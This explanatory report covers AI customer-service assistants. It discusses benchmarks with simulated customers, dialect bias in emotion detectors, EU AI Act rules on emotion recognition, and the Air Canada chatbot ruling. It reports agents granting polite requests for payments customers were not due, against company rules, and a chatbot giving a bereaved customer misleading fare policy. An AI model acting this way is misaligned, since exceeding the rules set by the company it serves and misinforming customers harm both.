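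Warmth can also affect the customer's judgement. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a small study of people using a chatbot to look things up, participants were more likely to agree with a warm chatbot when its answer was wrong. Warmth didn't change how often they checked the answers, and only seven mentioned the warmth in their comments. A customer may therefore be more likely to accept a wrong refund decision from a friendly assistant without realising why.

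A developer can reduce the risk by limiting when the assistant is warm. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it scored higher than with any of the other seven instructions they tried. In the kettle case, an assistant following that instruction could acknowledge the wait in one sentence, then say plainly that the refund went to the closed account and that a worker has to redirect it.

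## Testing with question sets, simulated customers and real people

A developer can easily write an instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, but also has to find out whether the assistant follows it with actual customers. Fixed questions are the cheapest way to test a model's social common sense, but they show the least about how it would treat a customer. Simulated customers come closer to the real job, and real people closer still, but both cost more to test with.

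### Question sets

Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions that Maarten Sap and colleagues published in 2019, is one of the best-known tests of social common sense. In one item, Alex has spilled food on the floor, and the model has to choose whether Alex will next want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. The story doesn't mention that people usually clean up after themselves, so the model has to supply that knowledge.

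Items like this measure whether a model can identify what people usually want, feel and do in a situation described to it. A booking assistant gets no such description and no set of three options to choose from. It has to infer from "After six" that the customer is repeating a condition, then search the calendar and write a reply.

Leading models do about as well as people on collections of such questions. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined adapted Social IQa items with tests of false beliefs, implied meaning, cultural norms and several less social abilities. They gave a selection to 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 36 people. The best model scored 66.8 overall, compared with 66.7 for engineers, 65.8 for doctoral students and 62.7 for high-school students. The median model scored 57.9.

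Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance on the real task the test stands for. For these assistants, that task is serving the public well. Gevers and Daelemans measured criterion validity for Social IQa and three other tests of common sense. WinoGrande tests what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to, HellaSwag tests which continuation of an everyday scene is plausible, and Physical IQa tests how objects behave. The researchers also used a reworked version of each test, with faulty questions removed or the wording changed. They ran 23 models on all eight versions and on eight further tasks that require inferring what is implied but not stated.

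Strong models tend to do well at everything, so a correlation between two tests may only reflect general ability. To allow for this, Gevers and Daelemans added control tests of grammar, mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. They predicted each model's score on another task from its size and control scores, then checked whether adding the common-sense scores improved the prediction. They tested each prediction on a family of models, such as Llama 3, that they had left out when fitting it.

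| Further task | Questions | What it tests | Did common-sense scores help predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 192 | What a person wrongly believes | Yes |
| TRIP | 100 | Whether a series of physical events is possible | Yes |
| Presupposition | 201 | What a sentence takes for granted | Somewhat |
| Implicature | 121 | What a speaker implies | On one of two measures |
| Indirect Requests | 64 | Whether a remark is a request | On one of two measures |
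| TimeDial | 60 | Time and events in a dialogue | On the only usable measure |
| SARC7 | 100 | Sarcasm | No |
| CEI | 31 | Emotion in context | No |

The gain was largest for False Beliefs. With the common-sense scores, the best prediction accounted for 48% of the variation in the models' accuracy, whereas without them it was worse than predicting the average accuracy for every model. For TRIP, adding the scores raised the share from 4% to 45%.

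Sarcasm and emotion in context matter more with a frustrated customer, but the common-sense scores didn't help predict how well an unfamiliar family of models would handle them. Even more oddly, models with higher common-sense scores tended to do worse at implicature, as measured by macro-F1. A salon that chose its model by those scores could therefore end up with one that misses what "After six" implies.

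The common-sense tests were also a poor guide to which model was best. A model's rank on one of them differed from its rank on a further task by an average of six places out of 23. The reworked versions predicted no better than the originals. Social IQa predicted the social tasks better than other tasks, but so did tests that weren't about people, which suggests its score doesn't isolate a social skill.

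Some of these failures may be due to chance. CEI had only 31 questions, so one answer moved a model's score by more than three points, and two equally good models could easily differ by ten points. But sample size can't explain all of the failures, because the sarcasm and TRIP tasks each had about 100 questions and only TRIP was predictable. The successes are uncertain too. No correlation remained statistically significant when Gevers and Daelemans controlled for size, family and general ability together, though 23 models are few for such an analysis.

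The researchers also used old open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to each option, without letting it reason or write a reply. The relationships could be different for current models.

### τ-bench and Pass^k

τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests much more of a service agent's job. It uses a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. The simulated user has instructions, such as which items to return, and reveals them in conversation. The agent has a company policy, a database of orders or bookings, and tools for changing it. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

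*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) explains that a task counts as complete only if the database ends up exactly as the correct solution would leave it and the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires. Software can check both conditions without anyone judging the conversation. But neither condition covers manners, so an agent that handles a refund correctly can pass even if it is rude to the customer.

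Language models choose their words partly at random, so an assistant may complete a task once and fail it the next time. Pass^k measures reliability as the share of tasks that an assistant completes in all of *k* separate attempts. If the chance of success on a task is *p* each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p*<sup>k</sup>. An assistant with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would have a 73% chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

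Testers can estimate Pass^k from any number of runs that is at least *k*. If an agent completes a task in *c* of *n* runs, the task contributes

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With two successes in three runs, for example, only one of the three possible pairs of runs consists of two successes, so the task adds ⅓ to the total for Pass^2. The average over all tasks is the agent's score.

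### Simulated customers with feelings

τ-bench doesn't vary the customer's mood. A 2025 successor called τ-Trait added traits such as impatience and confusion, and Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, added 22 emotions. They wrote 580 tasks in ten domains, including airlines, telehealth and banking. The emotions belong to five families: anger (which includes frustration), fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment. Each emotion can occur with three levels of politeness, three of urgency and three of trust, which makes 594 possible moods (22 × 3 × 3 × 3).

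The simulated user's instructions also allow it to quit if the agent ignores its feelings, asks too many redundant questions, repeats itself without making progress or is dismissive. The agent fails if the user quits before the task is complete, so the agent's manner can affect its score.

GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did best when a related model, GLM-5.2, played the user. It completed 78.6% of tasks on average over three runs, and 66.5% in all three. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, the second figure would have been only 48.6% (0.786³). The published scores for Pass^1, Pass^2 and Pass^3 are enough to work out where the difference comes from:

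| Successes in three runs | Actual share of tasks | Share if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 66.5% | 48.6% |
| Two | 14.3% | 39.7% |
| One | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| None | 11.3% | 1.0% |

The tasks weren't equally hard. GLM-5.3 failed about 11% of them every time, and because so many of its failures were on the same tasks, it could complete most of the others every time. A company can find a task that always fails by testing it once. The 22% of tasks with mixed results are harder to detect, because the assistant may complete them in a demonstration and then fail with a customer.

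Singh and colleagues set the simulated user's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, to zero. Three runs with real customers would probably have varied more, because people describe the same problem in different ways.

The choice of simulated user made an even bigger difference. When Qwen3-235B played the user instead of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's average fell from 78.6% to 51.9%, and its Pass^3 from 66.5% to 31.7%. On the retail tasks alone, its Pass^3 fell from 94.3% to 45.7%. Every model that Singh and colleagues tested did worse with Qwen3-235B as the user. The same four models had the highest averages with both users, though GLM-5.3 lost first place to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The test may be a reasonable way to compare agents, but it can't establish how reliable an agent would be with the public.

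### Whether emotion caused the failures

Singh and colleagues conclude that performance drops substantially when users are emotional. Showing that would require a comparison with scores for neutral users on the same tasks. They prepared a version of each task without the emotion but report no results for it. GLM-5.3 failed a third of the tasks at least once, which may be because the customers were upset or because the tasks were hard.

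The paper's error analysis suggests that hard tasks explain many of the failures. A language model reviewed 6,961 failed conversations, mostly from small agents, and sorted the agents' faults into 15 types. The most common was misreading the request or a tool's result, at 15.9%. Neglecting the user's feelings accounted for less than 1.7% in every domain. Emotion may still contribute to failures, because an upset customer may word a request in a way that is easier to misread.

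In the conversations that Singh and colleagues generated for training, the user ended only 526 of the 4,325 failed attempts (12%). Frustration was more common among these users than in the other failures (13.7% compared with 9.1%), but their most common emotion was excitement, at 29.3%. Excitement was also common in the other failures, so the customer in a failed attempt on this test is often in a good mood.

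*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent with simulated customers who bring it support tickets. In the baseline, a plain, cooperative customer got the right outcome 66% of the time. All 13 other kinds of behaviour led to lower rates. Customers who gave a wrong detail and corrected it in the next message had the lowest rate, less than half the baseline, often because the agent had already acted on the wrong detail. The next lowest rates were for customers who demanded a human and customers whose alarm or calm didn't match the urgency of the problem.

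That last group directly tests whether an agent separates a customer's need from the customer's mood, and the agents often didn't. The customer's tone influenced the priority agents gave a ticket, although the company's rules set priorities by other criteria. Politeness also influenced payments. When customers who weren't entitled to a payment politely asked for an exception, about nine in ten agents paid, even if they had the relevant rule. Most of those that refused had to complete a checklist of conditions before any payment.

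The comparison with the baseline isn't perfect, because each ticket was tested with only one kind of customer behaviour. The self-correcting customers may have had harder tickets than the cooperative ones. To rule that out, the researchers would have to run the same tickets with both kinds of customer.

### How simulated customers differ from people

All these results also depend on how well a language model imitates a customer. To check this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

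They combined the comparison into an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four describe behaviour: style, how much information the user gives at a time, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real users, and the sixth compares their ratings of the agent. For each behaviour, the researchers compared the simulator's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

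score = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

The score is 100 when the two rates are equal. For example, people kept 29.0% of their messages short, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, which gives a score of about 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. A realistic ceiling is 92.7, the score people got when Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of participants with one another. More capable models weren't always better at playing a customer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, below the smaller GPT-4o mini at 72.1. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

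| Share of messages that were… | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to give all their details at once. A real customer might start with only a first name and a request for help with a return, while a simulator might supply a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. The agent then has little to ask for, so the tester can't see how well it handles customers who leave things out.

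When a conversation went badly, people were more likely than simulators to blame the agent, with remarks such as "This is ridiculous", and to ask why it couldn't just waive the fee. Simulators more often suggested another way forward, for example by offering an email address instead. An agent that has only dealt with simulators has had little practice with the customers who most need it to notice that something is wrong.

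The size of this difference is less certain. Zhou and colleagues counted words and phrases in all of a user's messages, not only in those that followed a mistake. By this measure, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 came fairly close to people, scoring about 88, while groups of people compared with each other scored 93.5. Their general style was much further off, at 47 and 45 compared with 87. The best simulators may therefore complain about as much as people do but write in a different style.

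GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The agent scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. In a small trial with GPT-5 mini, instructing the simulator to behave more like a person improved some behaviours, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users also rate agents too generously. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and gave much higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The software's verdicts didn't match people's either. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it had marked as successes.

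The participants may be wrong in some of these cases, because they can't see the database. The kettle customer who typed "ok thanks", for example, didn't know that the worker would enter the wrong account number. The software's verdict can also be wrong, such as when an agent solves the problem in a way the task's author didn't foresee. A tester needs both verdicts, because the person knows whether the conversation helped them and the database shows what happened.

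### Which people the simulators resemble

Seshadri and colleagues asked whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They first ran the 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that simulated the user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

Then they chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were based on how many times GPT-4o had completed a task in five attempts with a simulated user, from zero to five, so its average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did four tasks each. They were grouped by country, dialect and age, with about 40 people in each group.

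| Participants in the United States | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users, by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| All | 45.2% | 15.1 points |

The simulated average almost exactly matched the result for speakers of Standard American English but was more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English, even though the tasks and the agent were the same. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap reached 19 points, though one of those groups had only 22 members. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

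Even the match for Standard American English was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Among all US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three runs out of five. Chance may explain some of the first result. An agent that can complete a task one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so the lowest level probably included tasks that the agent could sometimes complete. The drop from 60% to 39.0% on the moderate tasks is harder to explain by chance.

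The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users, but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people, typically because the person was ambiguous, misunderstood the task or did only part of it. But many of these failures could equally be attributed to the agent's lack of social common sense, since a good clerk routinely deals with ambiguous and mistaken customers.

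As in the study by Zhou and colleagues, simulated users were too polite. They used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. In this study, however, telling the simulators to be less polite narrowed the gap for some of the groups they had represented worst. The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether better instructions help, so a company would have to check its own simulator against its own customers.

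The volunteers in both studies were acting out someone else's problem. If that made them calmer than real customers, the gap between simulated users and real customers is probably wider than the studies measured.

### A combined test

Suppose the shop that sold the faulty kettle wants to know whether a new version of its assistant treats frustrated customers better than the old one. The shop could combine four kinds of evidence, starting with the cheapest.

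**Matched pairs.** The shop takes 100 situations from its own records and writes two versions of each, changing one fact so that the right decision changes too. Devanathan and colleagues use twin tickets of this kind, which begin with the same message. In one twin of the kettle case, the customer's old account is closed. In the other it is still open, so the assistant can send the money again. The shop then writes a calm and a frustrated version of each twin, much as health researchers rewrite patients' messages, making 400 conversations.

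The customer's messages should be fixed up to the point of decision. Otherwise a simulated user might reveal more when calm than when frustrated, and the two versions would no longer contain the same facts. The assistant passes if its decision differs between twins and stays the same between moods. Suppose the 200 pairs of calm and frustrated conversations turn out like this:

| | Right when frustrated | Wrong when frustrated |
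|---|---|---|
| **Right when calm** | 140 | 20 |
| **Wrong when calm** | 8 | 32 |

The assistant is right with 80% of calm customers and 74% of frustrated ones. Only the 28 pairs with different results affect this gap. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of such pairs in each direction and *n* is the number of all pairs, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 6 points, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

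or 2.6 points. The gap is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real. If the shop had tested calm and frustrated customers on different sets of 200 cases, the standard error would have been 4.2 points, and the same gap could easily have been chance. Running every conversation three times would also give a Pass^3 for each mood, and could reveal an assistant that is merely less consistent with frustrated customers.

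To check whether the assistant can recognize frustration, the shop also has it label each customer as calm or frustrated in a separate run, as in the experiments on voice. A few people should label the conversations too. If they can't hear or read the frustration, the test is at fault.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the ranking holds. These people should differ in age and dialect, given what Seshadri and colleagues found. If these tests reveal nothing alarming, the shop can try both versions of its assistant on randomly chosen customers.

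Afterwards the shop asks each customer whether the problem is solved and how frustrated they were at the worst moment. It should also text the questions to people who hung up, since they are the most likely to be unhappy. Many won't answer, so the shop should compare response rates for the two versions before comparing the answers.

A week after the call, the shop checks whether the money arrived, whether the customer got in touch again about the same problem, and whether a worker had to reverse the assistant's decision. When comparing two versions of the assistant, the shop should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to one version. Otherwise, a customer whose problem the old version didn't solve on Monday might call back on Tuesday and reach the new version, and the shop would count the old version's failure against the new one.

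This stage needs the most customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two rates near *p*, each group needs about

16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

people. Suppose 43% of the shop's customers get in touch again within a week, as at Alibaba, and the shop hopes to reduce this to 40%. It would need about 4,300 customers in each group. A small shop may not have that many, and would have to settle for detecting only a larger improvement.

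The four kinds of evidence may disagree, and the pattern can help the shop find the fault:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same decisions for both moods, and the assistant recognises the frustration | It separates mood from need | Go on to real customers |
| Same decisions, but it doesn't recognise the frustration | It may be fair only because it notices nothing | Fix the detection, then repeat the pairs |
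| Good results with simulated users, poor ones with people | The simulated users are too easy | Rewrite them using real conversations |
| Customers report less frustration but return just as often | The assistant is more pleasant but solves no more problems | Look at its tools and the refund process |
| Fewer customers return, but they report more frustration | Some may have given up | Ask those who left whether they got their money |

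## Whether reading customers' moods makes a service more trustworthy

Suppose the kettle shop's tests show that its new assistant notices more frustration and that customers leave happier. Customers would probably trust it more, but a pleasant assistant can win trust it doesn't deserve. To be trustworthy, a service has to get things right, admit what it can't do and not work against the customer.

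The case for reading customers' moods has four premises:

1. Many frustrated customers don't say that they are frustrated.
2. A service that fails to notice leaves them worse off.
3. Assistants can detect frustration well enough to prevent this.
4. Companies will use what they detect for the customer's benefit.

The four premises, if true, show only that social inference would help make a service trustworthy. The conclusion that a trustworthy service needs social inference requires a fifth premise, that nothing simpler, such as a button that connects customers to a human, would work as well.

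The argument also conflates inferring needs with inferring moods. When a customer repeats "After six", a clerk infers that the customer needs an evening appointment and is mildly annoyed. The case for inferring the need is much stronger than the case for inferring the mood.

### Customers who don't complain

The first premise is true if "say so" means putting the feeling into words. Telepathy Labs' list of insults and words for negative feelings identified one of about 185 frustrated callers. In the American survey of customer rage, half of those who felt rage said they had not raised their voices.

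But the frustrated callers in the first example did show their frustration, which is how experts could label it from the transcripts. Other customers show nothing, and some of them leave straight after a bad reply, as Saito and colleagues found, so a detector has no further message to read. An assistant could still help some of these people by checking its replies before sending them. If a customer has asked for an evening appointment and the assistant is about to offer 2:30, it can catch the mistake before the customer has reason to be annoyed.

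Whether the second premise holds depends on what the assistant misses. The customer waiting for a kettle refund lost money because the shop had sent the refund to a closed account. An assistant that traced the payment for everyone who asked would have found the problem without knowing how anyone felt. Assistants often miss needs like this. The 16 models that Wang and colleagues tested detected an average of only one in five unstated conflicts when they answered users.

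Missing a customer's mood probably does some harm too. Klein's experiment and Alibaba's both suggest this, although in Zhang and Narayandas' experiment more empathetic messages did little for customers whose deliveries kept going wrong. None of these experiments compared two groups that got the same repair but differed in whether their mood was read, so it is hard to say how much mood reading adds once the assistant has understood the problem.

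### Whose moods the software misreads

Whether a frustration detector is good enough depends on how common frustration is and what the service does when the detector flags it. It also depends on the customer, because a detector that is fairly accurate on average can be much less accurate for some groups than for others.

The best measured example concerns dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared how emotion models treat African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and General American English, using 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area. The researchers scored each tweet for AAVE features. For tweets with many, they used labels only from African American annotators fluent in AAVE, since other annotators might make the same mistakes as the models.

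Among tweets that annotators had judged free of anger, SpanEmo, a popular model for detecting emotion in text, detected anger in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Models based on GPT and BERT also had a false-alarm rate more than twice as high for AAVE.

The researchers then linked the tweets to census data. Neighbourhoods with a higher proportion of African American residents had more predicted anger (a correlation of 0.27) and slightly less predicted joy (−0.10). These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than the labelled tweets, because the proportion of African American residents accounts for about 7% of the variation in predicted anger between neighbourhoods and 1% of the variation in predicted joy, and people in different neighbourhoods may also tweet about different things.

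These rates come from tweets and could well differ in customer service. If they were the same, a service with 950 calm customers from each group would wrongly label about 238 speakers of General American English and 570 speakers of African American Vernacular English as angry.

The harm would depend on how the label is used. If it brings a human sooner, the second group might even benefit from the error, except for those who didn't want to wait for one. If it warns workers that a caller is angry, 570 calm people would meet someone prepared for an argument. The assistant may also serve these customers less well to begin with, as in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment. A worker who sees an "angry" label may blame the customer's temper for the assistant's failure.

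There is less evidence on culture, age and disability. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) warn that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary. Ang and colleagues found that slow speech, long vowels and a raised voice went with frustration, but a person who has had a stroke may speak slowly, and a person who is hard of hearing may speak loudly. A detector might mistake their speech for frustration. That risk is a reason to test the detector on such callers, but we can't tell from this how often it would be wrong.

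Defenders of mood reading can reply that human clerks misjudge people too, and that a company can at least measure and correct its software's errors. Measuring them is feasible if the company pays people from each group to label conversations, but correcting them is harder. To set a separate alarm threshold for each dialect, the company would have to work out which dialect a customer speaks. If it did this by guessing the customer's race from their voice, it would run into the EU's ban on using biometric data to infer race.

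A better remedy may be to rely less on customers' tone and more on events, such as the assistant making an offer that ignores a condition the customer stated. If the assistant mishears speakers of one dialect more often, they will have to repeat themselves more often, so an alarm triggered by repetition will go off more often for them. Those extra alarms are justified because these customers do face more obstacles.

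### What companies do with the reading

The fourth premise is about motives, and a company can have many for reading customers' moods. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples explaining the EU's AI Act, describes a call-centre system that infers customers' emotions from tone, pitch and volume. A company might use it to compile satisfaction statistics, troubleshoot, improve its customer-care department, or decide when to pass an angry caller to a human. Only the last use is sure to affect the caller on the line.

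The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices also mention software that infers customers' emotions from voice messages or the way they type, to choose personalised messages and advertisements. These examples are legal illustrations and don't show how many companies use such software. But they show that a company could use the same emotion detection to prompt sales offers as well as apologies from an assistant.

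Help can be hard to tell from salesmanship even when the results are good. In Zhang and Narayandas' experiment, some customers' moods improved when they tried to cancel a subscription. A customer who was paying for too large a plan may have been glad to be offered a smaller one, but one who had already decided to leave had to get through a sympathetic conversation first. The company keeps a subscriber either way, so it can't tell these cases apart from its own figures.

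One check is to compare cancellation requests from customers whose mood the software flagged with requests from other customers. If both groups succeed as often and as quickly, the company probably isn't using the flagged customers' feelings to keep them. The company could also keep mood readings away from the software that sets prices and makes offers, and delete them when the conversation ends.

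A company could mean well in responding to customers' moods and still be unfair to patient customers. One worker might have 12 callers waiting, each of whom needs five minutes. If software moves the last three to the front because they sound angry, each of them waits 45 minutes less, and each of the other nine waits 15 minutes longer. The total wait is the same (3 × 45 = 9 × 15), so all the time saved for the angry callers is added to the waits of the calmer ones. If customers notice, more of them will have a reason to sound angry next time.

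Giving in to a charming customer is no fairer than giving in to an angry one. Most of the agents in Devanathan and colleagues' test granted polite requests for money that the customer wasn't due.

Callers are sometimes furious because their problem is serious, so an assistant that ignored anger would lose evidence. It can use the anger as a reason to look into the problem, then set the priority by what it finds. A calm caller whose medicine is missing would then go ahead of an angry one whose kettle is the wrong colour.

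### Whether customers know

Few customers would guess that a company is analysing their voice for anger. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they use an emotion recognition system on them, which it defines as a system intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This data includes faces, voices, gestures and typing rhythm, but not the meaning of the words people type.

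| What the software does | Position under the AI Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Infers frustration only from the words of a chat | Not emotion recognition |
| Infers frustration from the rhythm of a customer's typing | Emotion recognition; the company must inform the customer |
| Infers anger from a caller's voice to decide on a transfer | Emotion recognition; the company must inform the caller |
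| Registers that a caller's voice is raised and infers nothing from it | Not emotion recognition |
| Tracks the anger of call-centre workers | Banned, with narrow exceptions |

The examples of emotions in the Act's preamble don't include frustration, but the European Commission treats that list as open and counts frustration as an emotion in an example about people playing video games.

On the evidence so far, language models detect frustration better from a whole transcript than from tone of voice. By excluding plain text, the Act oddly regulates the less reliable method and leaves out the one that companies are more likely to find useful. One reason to treat voice differently is that customers choose their words but have much less control over their voices. But someone who types "After six" to a salon is also unlikely to expect to be scored for frustration.

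Some systems are hard to classify. An assistant that transcribes a call and analyses only the transcript seems to fall outside the definition, although the Commission's example of text analysis concerns the tone of an article rather than a transcribed call. A voice-native model processes the caller's tone even if nobody intends it to. Because the definition is based on the system's purpose, its application to such a model may depend largely on whether the company instructs the model to detect emotion.

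The duty to inform has applied since 2 August 2026. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires the company to tell people about the system clearly, no later than their first exposure to it. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, advises in *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition* that the notice can be written, spoken or an icon, and that the company should adapt it to the people concerned, such as children or people with disabilities.

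A company must tell people that it is reading their emotions but doesn't have to explain why, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A caller may therefore learn that software is listening for anger without learning whether anger will get them a human agent or a special offer. AKOS points out that data protection law may still require the company to give its reasons. The duty to tell people also covers recordings that a company analyses after the call, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

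Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has forbidden AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may still track its customers' anger, for example to help workers cope with angry callers, but not its workers' anger. Since both voices are on the line, the company would need to make sure that its software analyses only the customer's. The European Commission also lets companies use such software on workers for the workers' own training, provided that the results never reach the people who decide on promotions and can't affect the workers' jobs.

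The ban is based on the imbalance of power between employers and workers. Customers can usually go elsewhere, which is a fair reason to treat them differently. That reason is less convincing when only one company supplies their water.

The Act classifies emotion recognition used on customers as high-risk instead of banning it. This brings duties in areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private call centre that installs software in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly could therefore avoid the duties altogether.

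Other laws apply in the meantime. The AI Act bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and these bans can cover the use of customers' emotions in marketing if all their conditions are met. EU consumer law also forbids practices, in text or voice, that fall short of professional diligence and distort what the average consumer would buy. The guidelines on prohibited practices aren't binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the bans mean.

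### A visible route to a human

The fifth premise, that nothing simpler would work as well, is the easiest to challenge. A company could put a "speak to a person" button on every screen and let customers decide when to press it. The button doesn't require guessing anyone's mood, works equally well in any dialect and gives angry customers no advantage over calm ones.

The earlier hand-off costs allow a rough comparison. Suppose 50 of 1,000 customers are frustrated, a needless transfer costs £6, a missed frustrated customer costs £30, and asking a customer if they want a human costs £1. The detector is GPT-4o without examples. Suppose also that 80% of frustrated customers and 10% of the others choose a human when offered one, whether by a button or a question.

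| Approach | Frustrated customers who reach a human | Others who reach a human | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button, no detector | 40 | 95 | £870 |
| Detector, automatic transfer | 48 | 162 | £1,030 |
| Detector, then a question | 38 | 16 | £660 |

The button leads to fewer wasted transfers than automatic transfer does and reaches nearly as many frustrated customers. The detector works best when it only prompts a question. The button's count of wasted transfers may be too high, because it includes 95 calm customers who had all asked for a human.

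The button's cost depends on how many frustrated customers would press it. If only half did, the cost would rise to £1,320, making the button the most expensive of the three options. It costs less than automatic transfer only if at least 69% press it. The first premise matters here, because people who would rather leave with a "thanks anyway" than complain may not press a button either. A company can offer both, with a button for everyone and a question for customers who seem to be struggling and haven't pressed it.

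A button is also of limited use when nobody is there to answer, as at a salon at eleven at night. The customer then depends entirely on the assistant to understand "After six".

A reversal at the Swedish payments company Klarna suggests how much companies themselves value letting customers reach a human. In February 2024, Klarna reported that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a human if they want one. Klarna began recruiting people again but kept the assistant.

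The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union said calls were actually increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

Neither company clearly gave in to customers' complaints, since Siemiatkowski spoke of quality in general and the bank was in a dispute with a union. But both responded to their problems by keeping more people available, and neither presented better mood detection as the solution.

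Lawmakers have also favoured access to a human. In the EU, the right is piecemeal:

- The General Data Protection Regulation provides for human intervention in certain decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A refused loan could qualify, but a badly timed haircut wouldn't.
- The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediaries to offer users a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools.
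- Directive 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, gives consumers a right to human intervention when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. Member states have had to apply it since 19 June 2026.

Spain has gone further with Law 10/2025, passed in December 2025, which requires large companies and providers of basic services to let customers speak to a person on request. The law gave companies a year to adapt.

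The United States has no general federal right of this kind. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require companies to disclose the use of AI in customer service and to transfer customers to a human in the United States if they ask. California has a narrower law, AB 578, which requires food-delivery platforms to let customers reach a person when an automated system can't deal with their problem.

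All these rules depend on the customer's request or the kind of decision, so nobody has to detect a mood. Like the button, they help only if the customer knows about the right and is willing to use it.

### Who answers for a pleasant mistake

A customer who never reaches a human has to rely on what the assistant tells them. The best-known ruling on who pays when the assistant is wrong is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

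Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out requests made after the trip.

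Moffatt booked the flight, and a return flight a few days later, for a total of C$1,630.36, and applied for the reduction within the week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

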